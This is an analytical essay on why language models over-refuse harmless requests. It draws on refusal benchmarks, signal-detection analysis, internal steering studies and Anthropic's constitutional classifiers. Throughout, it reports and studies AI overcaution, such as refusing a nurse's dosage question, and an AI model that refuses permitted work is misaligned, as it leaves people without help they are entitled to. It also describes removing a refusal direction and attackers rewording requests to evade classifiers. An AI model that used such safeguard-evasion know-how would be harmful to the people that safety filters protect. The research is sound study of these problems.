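Anthropic gave a version of this explanation in March 2024, when it announced three Claude 3 models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus (from smallest to largest). It said that earlier Claude models often made "unnecessary refusals that suggested a lack of contextual understanding" and that all three new models were significantly less likely to refuse borderline prompts (announcement reproduced in AIwire, 2024).

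From Claude 2.1 to Claude 3 Opus, the rate of wrong refusals fell from 35.1% to 9% on *XSTest*, according to Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3*, and from 52.9% to 9.0% on *OR-Bench*, according to Cui and colleagues. These figures don't show why the rates fell. The card describes a wrong refusal as a case where the model "incorrectly categorizes a prompt as unsafe", which implies that the model misread the prompt. But the rate would also include cases where the model recognized a prompt as harmless and refused anyway.

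Haiku is a useful check on the explanation. It did worse than Claude 2.1 on a reading test about short stories (80.2% against 85.5%), yet it refused 20.9% of the harmless *OR-Bench* prompts, less than half Claude 2.1's rate. Haiku could still have been better at noticing a harmless purpose, since that is a different skill from following a story. Targeted training is at least as plausible a cause of its lower refusal rate. Anthropic had collected harmless requests that Claude 2.1 refused from customer feedback, and worked on those cases when developing Claude 3.

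### Five model families on OR-Bench

Anthropic's claim was about an old generation of models and a new one. To compare models by size, we can use the smallest and largest that Cui and colleagues tested in each of five families. The table gives their refusal rates and the values of d' and c calculated from those rates.

| Model | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.9% | 99.7% | 3.6 | −1.0 |
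| Claude 3 Opus | 9.0% | 98.1% | 3.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 16.5% | 99.6% | 3.6 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.9% | 99.7% | 3.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% | 95.0% | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.2% | 78.7% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Mistral Small | 1.5% | 79.7% | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral Large | 1.4% | 72.8% | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 4.4% | 85.0% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 5.1% | 94.4% | 3.2 | 0.0 |

The larger model has the higher d' in two families and the lower d' in three. Opus and Llama 3 70B refused far fewer harmless requests than the smaller models in their families, but they also answered more harmful ones, so most of the drop in over-refusal seems to come from a looser cutoff for refusing. Qwen 1.5 best supports the understanding explanation, but the larger model's advantage came from refusing more harmful requests, and its over-refusal rate was about the same as the smaller model's.

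Small differences in d' mean little here. Haiku answered only about 2 of the 600 harmful prompts, so one or two more answers would noticeably change its d'. Cui and colleagues also counted refusals of harmless prompts with a keyword search and refusals of harmful ones with GPT-4.

The choice of test can reverse the ranking of smaller and larger models. *OR-Bench* includes a hard subset of about 1,000 harmless prompts, which Cui and colleagues chose because at least three of a group of mostly large models had refused them. This selection method makes larger models look worse. As Llama 2 increases in size, its over-refusal rate falls from 16.5% to 13.9% on the full benchmark but rises from 87.4% to 96.0% on the hard subset.

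### Two kinds of error in 21 open models

Models of about the same size can differ more than models of very different sizes from the same family. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) used language models to judge over 7 million responses from 21 open models to four benchmarks. On *OR-Bench*, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8%, a gap that size can't explain. Both gave harmful answers to 0.3% or less of the harmful prompts, so Llama's extra refusals made it almost no safer.

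Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that behavior varies less within model families than between them, and that training after pretraining therefore matters more than size. The evidence for the first claim is weak, because their test of differences between the Llama and Qwen families was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance). Llama's over-refusal on *OR-Bench* also fell from 11.1% in Llama 3 8B to 3.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. That drop is evidence against consistency within families, but it supports the claim that training matters more than size, because Meta cut over-refusal by two thirds without making the model bigger.

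In their data, the larger of two similar models usually refused fewer harmless prompts, but not always for the same reason. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model refused fewer harmless prompts than its 7-billion one (0.13% against 0.26%) and also complied with fewer harmful ones (15.7% against 29.7%), so it was better at telling the two apart. Llama 3.3 70B refused fewer harmless prompts than Llama 3.1 8B (0.26% against 3.7%) but complied with more harmful ones (4.4% against 0.5%). If we count any safe response to a harmful prompt as a correct refusal, d' is about 4.4 for the smaller Llama and 4.5 for the larger, so almost all of the change is in the cutoff for refusing.

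Across all 21 models, over-refusal and harmful compliance were nearly uncorrelated (r = −0.03). This bears on the size question because differences in c alone would produce a negative correlation, while differences in d' alone would produce a positive one. For example, if two models both have a d' of 2, the one with a c of −0.5 refuses 31% of harmless requests and complies with 7% of harmful ones, while the one with a c of 0.5 refuses 7% of harmless requests and complies with 31% of harmful ones. If two models both have a c of 0, the one with a d' of 1 gets 31% of each kind of request wrong, while the one with a d' of 3 gets 7% of each wrong.

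When models differ in both ways, the two effects compete. With equal bell curves, the covariance of the two error rates across models, after we convert them to z-scores, is:

Var(d') / 4 − Var(c)

This is zero when d' is spread twice as widely as c. A correlation near zero can therefore occur when models differ greatly in understanding, provided they also differ in how readily they refuse, so it isn't evidence that neither factor matters.

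The result also depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Its d' is about 1.4, and the next lowest is about 2.7, so it seems unable to tell the two kinds apart. Without Airavata, the correlation calculated from the rates in *OR-Bench* is −0.40, which suggests that the other 20 models differ more in their cutoffs. With so few models, though, this correlation could be due to chance.

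Even Airavata is a doubtful example of poor understanding. It refused only 1.6% of the harmless prompts in *XSTest*, fewer than Llama 3 8B did, although those prompts are full of words such as "kill" that should mislead a model with a weak grasp of context. All the tests were also in English, which may not be the language a model built for India handles best.

Noise in the scoring could also hide a stronger relationship. The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal across models (r = 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.36). If that disagreement is a fair measure of the noise, a true correlation of −0.5 would appear as about −0.3.

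Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones. This is equivalent to −0.89 between the two errors, answering toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones, so it seems to contradict Al Hasan and Biswas's figure of −0.03. But the studies tested different models. Most of Cui and colleagues' models came from a few large developers and may have been similarly good at telling toxic prompts from harmless ones, in which case they would have differed mainly in their cutoff for refusing. Al Hasan and Biswas included many small regional models. They also counted safe answers to harmful prompts as successes, so a model could avoid harm without refusing.

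### Judging when to act

In October 2026, Dong and colleagues measured the two quantities more directly in 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models judged physical tool use rather than safety. Each question describes a situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. For example, using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room but not in a dangerously wet one, so a model has to understand both the situation and what the tool does.

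A fixed rule gives each question an evidence score from −3 to +3, based on how far the tool would move the situation toward normal. Sensitivity, which plays the role of d', is how steeply a model's rate of "yes" answers rises with this score. The criterion is the score at which the model would say yes half the time, so a positive criterion means the model is reluctant to act.

Sensitivity generally rose with model size within a family. In Qwen3 it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion, although in Qwen3.5 it peaked at 9 billion. Models with higher sensitivity also tended to have a higher d' on three of four other tests of when to act, even after Dong and colleagues adjusted for size. This supports the first half of the claim about small models, that they are worse at using the details of a situation. But those other tests involved calling software functions and asking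 for missing information, so the result may not apply to recognizing a nurse.

The criterion, by contrast, showed no relationship with size across all the models. Two releases of Mistral Small both had 24 billion parameters, but one was reluctant to act, with a criterion of +2.18, and the other was too ready to act, with a criterion of −1.10.

Within families, criteria moved toward zero as models grew. Dong and colleagues attribute part of this to rising sensitivity, because their criterion depends on the underlying bias divided by sensitivity. In Qwen3, however, the criterion fell from above +3 at 4 billion parameters to +0.14 at 32 billion, while sensitivity less than doubled, so the larger models must also have been less biased against acting. Readiness to act can therefore change with size within a family, even though size is a poor guide to readiness across families.

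We can't infer from these results how readily a model would refuse the nurse. A model's criterion on the physical questions was almost unrelated to its criterion on three of the four other tests, and its safety cutoff could be just as unrelated.

### Recent Claude models

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, let us compare models within more recent generations. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its Claude models, so we have to use product tier as a proxy. For example, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a faster, lower-cost complement to Opus 5.5, which suggests but doesn't prove that Sonnet is smaller.

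In the Claude 3 generation, Haiku and Sonnet refused about 21% of the harmless prompts in *OR-Bench*, and Opus refused 9%. Later generations reversed this order. On Anthropic's test of harmless requests about sensitive topics, Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% and Opus 4.5 refused 0.23%, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of a 2026 card, gives refusal rates of 0.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 0.71% for Opus 4.6 and 0.06% for Mythos Preview, a model from the tier above Opus.

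In both generations, Sonnet refused less than Opus, but Mythos Preview refused less than either of the 4.6 models. If understanding rises steadily with size, something else that affects refusals must also change between tiers. Mythos Preview also did slightly worse on harmful requests, responding harmlessly to 97.8% of them, compared with 99.3% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the difference came from questions about illegal and controlled drugs, so part of its lower refusal rate seems to come from a looser cutoff on that topic.

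Two other results for Opus 4.5 fit poorly with the understanding explanation. Reasoning at length before answering raised its over-refusal rate, although extra reasoning should help a model that misreads requests. Its needless refusals were concentrated in chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, as we would expect if its cutoff for refusing depended on the stakes.

The order changed again in the next generation. The commentary *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses* describes Sonnet 5 as "touchier on benign requests" than Opus. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, but also over-refused more, as we would expect from a stricter cutoff. A month later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It also reported very low over-refusal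 rates for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in tests on its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

These rates are useful only for comparing models on the same test. A rate of 0.23% means about 1 refusal in 435 requests. The 9% for Claude 3 Opus came from *OR-Bench*, which uses prompts that a language model wrote to provoke refusals. Anthropic also changed its own test between the Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 system cards, adding a category for illegal drugs and splitting and merging others, so the rise in the refusal rate may partly reflect different questions.

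### What changes along with size

A larger model usually differs from a smaller one in more than size. It may have been pretrained on more or different data, and developers also adjust later training to suit each size. Meta, for example, halved β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, for the larger Llama 2 models. The same difference in reward between refusing and complying would therefore eventually shift their log-odds of refusing twice as far.

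Many small models learn through distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs. This also complicates comparisons by size, because a small model might pick up a larger model's habit of refusing without the understanding that made the habit sensible. Dong and colleagues showed that imitation can shift a model's criterion with no significant change in its sensitivity. They altered a copy of Qwen3-8B to make it readier to act, then trained the original to match the copy's answers. The original's criterion moved from +2.33 to −2.11.

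Imitation can affect a model's safety in other ways. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 network on the outputs of its own, much larger R1 model. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, the resulting model gave harmful answers to 15.7% of the harmful *OR-Bench* prompts, while Qwen's own assistant of the same size gave none. Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompt study shows a similar gap in d' between Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's version of it.

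Training on the right examples can matter more than size, at least on a narrow task. When Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 1,200 of their questions with correct answers, its sensitivity on new questions of the same kind rose from 0.47 to 1.09. That gain is more than twice the difference in sensitivity between the 4-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, but it did not carry over to other tests. A developer who spends more on safety data for its flagship model could make that model better at recognizing harmless requests, and an outsider might credit the improvement to size.

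Safety policy may also depend on size. A more capable model can give more dangerous help, so the loss from a harmful answer, L, is higher and a stricter cutoff makes sense. This could explain why Opus sometimes refuses more than Sonnet even if it understands requests better. It might also explain some of the *RefusalBench* results, in which Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless biology requests as Sonnet 4.6, although separate classifiers could have contributed. But a company might instead give a small model a stricter cutoff because it trusts the model's judgment less. The small model's weaker understanding would then lead to more refusals indirectly, through the developer's choice of cutoff.

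### Holding the training fixed

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to give models of several sizes identical training after pretraining. They could start with models from one family pretrained on the same data, then use the same examples, reward model and β for each. None of the comparisons above does this. Kim and Kim came closer by training models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on the same kinds of refusals, but they were testing the wording of refusals, and their models did not all come from one family.

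The experiment should also vary the penalty for harmful answers, because in theory the effect of model size depends on it. Over-refusal should fall sharply with size if harmful answers are penalized far more than needless refusals, but should be low at every size if the two are penalized equally. If over-refusal fell with size under both penalties, that would suggest another cause, such as larger models being less likely to copy refusals from their training data.

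Even with identical training, a large model can learn more from 256 refusals than a small one, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with different numbers of examples and check that each model had finished learning. They could then ask every model for the maximum dose of paracetamol, once as a nurse on a ward and once as someone who says they want to take an overdose. If the small models refused both requests and the large ones refused only the overdose request, weak use of context would be a good explanation for the small models' refusals. If models of every size answered the nurse, the refusals of small commercial models would more likely come from how their developers trained them.

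## Measurements inside the model

An assistant that refuses to tell a nurse the maximum dose of paracetamol may have mistaken the question for a harmful one, or recognized that it was harmless and refused anyway. Refusal rates can't show which happened. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes the same point about harmful requests written in code. A model that handles them badly may represent their harmfulness poorly, or represent it well and fail to act on it. The first fault calls for better safety data, and the second for repairing the link between recognizing harm and refusing. If a developer has published a model's weights, researchers can try to identify the fault by examining the calculations that come before the reply.

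### Hidden states, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. In Llama 3.1 8B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

A property such as harmfulness may be spread across many of these numbers. To find it, researchers run two groups of prompts through the model and subtract one average from the other:

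direction = average hidden state of group A − average hidden state of group B

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 2) while harmless ones averaged (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (4, 0), so only the first number would distinguish the groups. Researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its hidden states while it runs. They can also remove the direction, here by setting the first number to zero. If the model's behavior changes, they can conclude that the direction has some causal influence on it, which they couldn't conclude from the difference between averages alone.

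In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controlled much of the refusal behavior in chat models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) repeated the removal on Llama 3.1 8B, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%.

Models usually refuse the harmful requests in such a comparison and answer the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Researchers often assumed that this refusal direction also represented harmfulness.

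### What the model represents before it refuses

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished how a model encodes harmfulness from how it encodes refusal by studying harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it answers.

A chat template adds a few tokens after the user's message to mark the end of the user's turn. When the researchers left these tokens out, models refused far fewer harmful instructions, which suggests that refusal partly forms at these tokens, after the model has read the request. The researchers therefore compared the hidden states at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

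At each position, they built one reference cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster each of the two kinds of error was closer to.

| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |
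| Harmful but answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |

At the end of the instruction, the models' internal representations of requests clustered by whether the requests were harmful, regardless of whether the model then refused. By the end of the prompt, the representations clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. The researchers also tested nearby tokens, but at none of them did both refused harmless requests and accepted harmful requests fall in the correct harmfulness cluster in every model.

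If the nurse's question followed this pattern, the model would have represented it as harmless and refused it a few tokens later. But the pattern is a tendency across groups of requests, so any single refusal could be an exception.

In an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers raise the counterargument that hidden states at the second position might still cluster by harmfulness if the model had changed its assessment of exactly the requests it handled wrongly. Clusters alone can't rule this out, so the researchers turned to steering.

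### The reply-inversion test

"LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately" calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1, where 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 that they are unrelated. But adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so refusals alone couldn't show what each one represented.

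The reply-inversion test gets around this by asking about harm directly. Zhao and colleagues described what a user wanted and asked whether the prompt could cause harm, telling the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Recognizing harm now requires a word that sounds like agreement. Their slides give two examples:

| What the user wants to make | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
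|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction made the model call a cake harmful, and reversing it made the model call a bomb harmless, so this direction seems to affect the model's judgment of harm. Adding the refusal direction left the answer about the cake at "No", but this is weak evidence on its own because a push toward the word "No" could hide a change of judgment. The bomb is a better test because, if the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have kept the answer at "Certainly". Instead, the answer changed to "No".

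The researchers had reported the share of "No" answers as a refusal rate. A reader of the online summary objected that "No" isn't a refusal in this test, because a model that really refused would decline to answer the question. If so, the test might even undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal. The researchers replied that they had named the direction for its usual effect, which may be a shallow one of producing words that mean refusal in context. They agreed that it was worth finding out whether models also represent the broader idea of declining. The objection weakens the interpretation of the refusal direction, but not the finding that the other direction changes answers about harm.

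Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions hardly changed how it represented their harmfulness. Training examples can therefore change what a model refuses without much effect on what it recognizes as harmful. The researchers tested only training toward compliance. If training toward refusal works the same way, a set of bare refusals could make a model overcautious about doses while it still represented the nurse's question as harmless.

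A model's behavior can also fail to match what it recognizes late in the network. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a simple classifier reading the hidden states at layer 20 flagged 62 of 200 harmful prompts as dangerous, but the model still answered those 62 harmfully.

### Evidence that look-alikes resemble harmful requests

In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models represent over-refused prompts much as they represent harmful ones. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take hidden states as input, to distinguish 100 malicious prompts from 100 ordinary ones. The probes did this well in versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, but they classified 100 harmless, risky-looking prompts from *OR-Bench* much like the malicious ones. The researchers conclude that models can't effectively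 tell malicious prompts from harmless ones that look risky.

This conclusion is doubtful because they read the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that models encode refusal rather than harmfulness. They had also removed ordinary prompts that the models might refuse, so a probe could have separated the training groups by detecting a coming refusal. Such a probe would flag over-refused prompts even if the model had represented them as harmless.

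Another of their results fits this reading. They translated Llama 3's hidden states at each layer into the words those states made most likely. Ordinary prompts produced words such as "sure" and "glad", malicious ones produced "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the *OR-Bench* prompts produced a mixture. These words are openings of replies, so they may reflect what the model was about to write more than how it classified the request.

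Wording could also have affected the probes' results, since *OR-Bench* prompts and malicious prompts share alarming vocabulary that most ordinary instructions lack. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious input relied heavily on trigger words and on how instructions were phrased. One set of probes scored at least 99% on four collections of malicious prompts but only 18% to 37% on their cleaned versions.

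Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness clusters could have the same weakness, but models can represent more than wording. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used closely matched harmful and harmless prompts from *XSTest*. A probe of the prompts' surface features scored only 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but probes of certain internal signals in the model Falcon-Mamba scored up to 0.99. That model, at least, represented a difference in harm that the surface features didn't reveal.

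### Different prompts and different layers

Maskey and colleagues measured activations at the final token, as Zhang and colleagues did, but got nearly the opposite result. They gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" The activations for the harmless prompts it refused lay among those for the prompts it answered on the same task, away from those for the harmful requests it refused. The direction from answered to over-refused prompts overlapped only partly with the usual refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17.

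Removing the usual refusal direction cut over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but cut refusals of harmful requests even more, from 65% to 20%. An adjustment specific to each task eliminated over-refusal and left refusals of harmful requests at 30%. Over-refusal therefore seems to involve more than a weak version of the signal behind proper refusals.

This doesn't establish that the model represented those tasks as harmless. The translation prompts all share an instruction to translate, which could make them group together regardless of how the model processes the sentence to be translated. The sample was also small, with 48 over-refused prompts from only two tasks. The nurse's question isn't part of a task like these, so it might behave more like the *OR-Bench* prompts.

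In their October 2026 analysis of Llama 2 7B, Chen and colleagues found that harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes formed visibly separate groups at layer 13 of 32, then overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. The 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model at first keeps the information that distinguishes look-alikes and becomes more conservative as that information passes through later layers. But they judged the overlap from two-dimensional plots, and groups that overlap in such a plot may still be separate in the full hidden states.

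*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly unrelated in late layers. A probe in the middle of that model could therefore pick up either one.

Most of the disagreement could thus come from where researchers looked and which prompts they used. A model might represent a look-alike as harmless at the end of the instruction but, by the end of the prompt, represent it much like other requests it is about to refuse. Researchers could test this by comparing the representations at both positions, at every layer, for one set of refused prompts with matched wording. Until someone does, Zhao and colleagues' result is the better evidence of what models recognize, because they tested their harmfulness direction by steering. But models may still fail to recognize some of the harmless requests they refuse.

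### Why correct examples can still fail

Overlap inside the model could also explain why over-refusal survives training that labels look-alikes correctly. For a harmless look-alike x, Chen and colleagues define the model's preference for refusing as:

m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

When the model takes a small training step on harmful requests paired with refusals, m changes by approximately:

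Δm ≈ η × (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

Each g is a gradient, which describes how the parameters must change to make a particular response more or less likely. Here g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for refusing and for answering the look-alike, g_harm is the average gradient for refusing harmful requests, and η is the step size. The dot product is larger when two gradients are more similar. If g_harm is more similar to g_refuse than to g_help, m rises and the model becomes more likely to refuse the look-alike.

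They found this imbalance in Llama 2 7B, using 1,200 prompts of each kind. The argument resembles Lu and colleagues' account of how refusals spread, but it compares two possible responses to the same look-alike. The gradients from harmful requests were also very similar to each other, so their effects add up, while gradients from look-alikes varied more. The similarity is probably due to how repetitive refusals are.

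Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 500 examples, including 100 look-alikes with helpful answers. In some versions they removed the part of each look-alike's gradient along the ten main directions of the harmful gradients. The table shows how often each version failed to comply with hard harmless prompts from *OR-Bench*.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmless prompts without a compliant answer |
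|---|---|
| Original | 74% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 34% |
| Shared gradient component removed | 28% |
| Also trained to separate look-alikes from harmful prompts | 23% |

Correctly labeled examples accounted for most of the improvement, and removing the shared component added another 6 percentage points. The repair tests the explanation indirectly, because it changes only the updates from look-alikes and leaves in place the harmful updates that are supposed to cause the problem. Chen and colleagues say they haven't shown that this coupling is the only cause of over-refusal.

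*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* also reports that its models more often refused everyday requests whose hidden states lay close to those of triggers from the training examples. This supports the example-based account, but closeness could reflect similar wording as easily as a judgment of harm.

### Asking the model

Asking a model why it refuses would be much simpler than measuring its internals. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether models can predict their refusals, a more basic ability than explaining them. Each model was given a request and predicted whether it would refuse, with a confidence score and a harm rating from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation, with no record of the prediction. The 300 requests, each with two paraphrases, covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful.

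In the table, d' measures how well a model's predictions separated requests it refused from requests it answered, and a negative c means the model leaned toward predicting refusal.

| Model | Correct predictions | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 |

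The models' predictions were least accurate on requests that they refused only some of the time, where predictions would be most useful. Between 56% and 79% of those predictions were correct. High confidence reliably indicated a correct prediction for the Claude models, whose most confident predictions were correct 98.3% of the time (Sonnet 4.5) and 96.4% of the time (Sonnet 4). It helped little with GPT-5.2, which made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence level, and not at all with Llama, whose most confident predictions were correct only 76.3% of the time. Llama often predicted that it would refuse requests that it normally answered, and only 69% of its predictions about those requests were correct.

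Even if a model predicted its own refusals perfectly, that wouldn't show what causes them. A model could predict that it will refuse questions about weapons just by associating the topic with refusal, without any access to what causes the refusal. Gondil's harm ratings are more relevant to the cause, because a model that rates a request as harmless and then refuses it probably didn't misread the request. Gondil used the ratings to study prediction errors and found that they were the strongest predictor of a wrong prediction, though the correlation was only 0.27.

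A reason given with a refusal is even weaker evidence. The model writes the reason as it writes the rest of the reply, by producing likely words, and those words may come from its training. Kim and Kim's models learned from explanations of why harmful requests were wrong, then sometimes gave similar explanations in response to harmless ones. If the assistant tells the nurse that it can't give doses because an overdose damages the liver, it may have judged the question dangerous or learned that sentence as the usual reply to questions about doses.

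A stated reason can still suggest an experiment. For example, if the assistant says it can't confirm the user is a nurse, researchers could try the system-prompt test for distrust.

### From a measurement to a cause

If a model represents a request as harmless and refuses it anyway, misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. The refusal could come from a habit learned from examples or from lopsided rewards, which can favor refusing even when harm is very unlikely. The measurement can't distinguish between the two.

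If the model represents the request as harmful, the result does even less to identify the cause. A small model might have failed to take the word "nurse" into account, while a more capable one might have learned from its training examples that "maximum dose" signals danger. A probe would give the same result in both cases, so researchers would have to compare models trained on different examples to find out which cause was responsible.

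For the nurse's question, researchers could write two prompts that differ only in whether the user is a nurse on a ward or someone planning an overdose, then compare the hidden states at the end of each instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions may vary between types of risk, so the reference clusters should come from medical requests. The researchers could then steer the model away from harmfulness on the nurse's prompt. If the model now gave the dose, its representation of harm had probably contributed to the refusal. If it gave the dose only when they steered it away from refusal, a misjudgment of harm would be a poor explanation.

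Measuring inside a model requires access to its internal calculations, which outside researchers don't have for Claude or GPT models. They can collect self-reports from these models, as Gondil did, but can't check them against hidden states. The internal experiments described here mostly used older open models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

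These methods cannot examine a separate classifier, even when the assistant's weights are public. If the classifier blocks the nurse's question, the assistant's hidden states might represent the request as harmless and show no sign of an upcoming refusal, because the assistant would have answered. The assistant also cannot report on a decision that another component made.

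## Tests that isolate the classifiers around a model

When a separate classifier blocks a request, the evidence is outside the assistant, such as in an error message or a log. Comparison with a second product that runs the same model behind different filters can also show what the classifier does. All of this evidence is available for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and Anthropic has explained many of its choices.

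### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers. The process starts with a constitution, which here means a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, not the document about Claude's character. One version, on chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. It permits listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, so it seems to allow the nurse's question about paracetamol.

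A language model with no safety training then writes requests in each category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers add paraphrases, translations, disguised attacks and ordinary harmless text, and fine-tune another language model to tell the harmful material from the rest. The classifier therefore learns the rules largely from labeled examples, and it could learn refusal triggers from them. Sharma and colleagues consider it essential to spell out what is permitted, because this limits over-refusal.

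An input classifier reads the request. An output classifier scores the answer while the assistant is writing it, and stops it as soon as the score passes a threshold. Long answers give the output classifier more chances to make a mistake. If each sentence in a 100-sentence answer had an independent 0.02% chance of wrongly pushing the score past the threshold, the classifier would cut off about 2% of such answers.

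To catch disguised attacks, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer together with the request. This might also help with harmless requests, since a dose limit means something different after a nurse's question than after a threat of suicide, but they didn't test that.

The researchers also trained probes on the assistant's own hidden states, and averaged the scores of neighboring tokens so that a single unusual score could not get a whole answer flagged. A classifier built this way isn't fully separate from the assistant, so if the assistant represents a harmless question as dangerous, the probe may make the same mistake.

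### Where the cutoff sits

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that blocked the most attacks within set limits on false alarms. One limit allowed 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Another allowed 5 extra points on *OR-Bench*, or one more refusal for every 20 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

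For Fable 5, Anthropic prioritized catching every harmful request, so it set the large safety margin described earlier. Anthropic says this margin also protects against people who find ways around the classifiers, because a minor bypass unlocks only the harmless requests inside the margin.

The earlier formulas for the best cutoff did not account for attackers who adapt. Suppose harmful requests score 3 standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average, and a cutoff 1 standard deviation above the harmless average catches 97.7% of harmful requests but also blocks 16% of harmless ones. If attackers learn to word their requests so that the scores fall by 1 standard deviation, the developer has to lower the cutoff by the same amount to keep catching 97.7%. The classifier then blocks 50% of harmless requests, even though those requests haven't changed.

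In July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what it wants Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to do:

| Type of request | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
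| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, security training | Allow |

This list helps to explain why a request was blocked. If Fable 5 turns away a professional penetration tester, it is following a deliberate policy. Anthropic accepts that such work is often legitimate, and says that it differs from an attack in who is doing it and with what authorization. If the classifier interrupts a programmer who is debugging, the safety margin is probably the cause, since Anthropic doesn't intend to block debugging.

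### Refusal rates on real traffic

The two papers on constitutional classifiers give four figures for real traffic.

| System | Target | Effect on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% refused |
| 2025 improved version | The same | About 1.74% refused |
| 2025 improved version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
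| 2026 version | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05% flagged |

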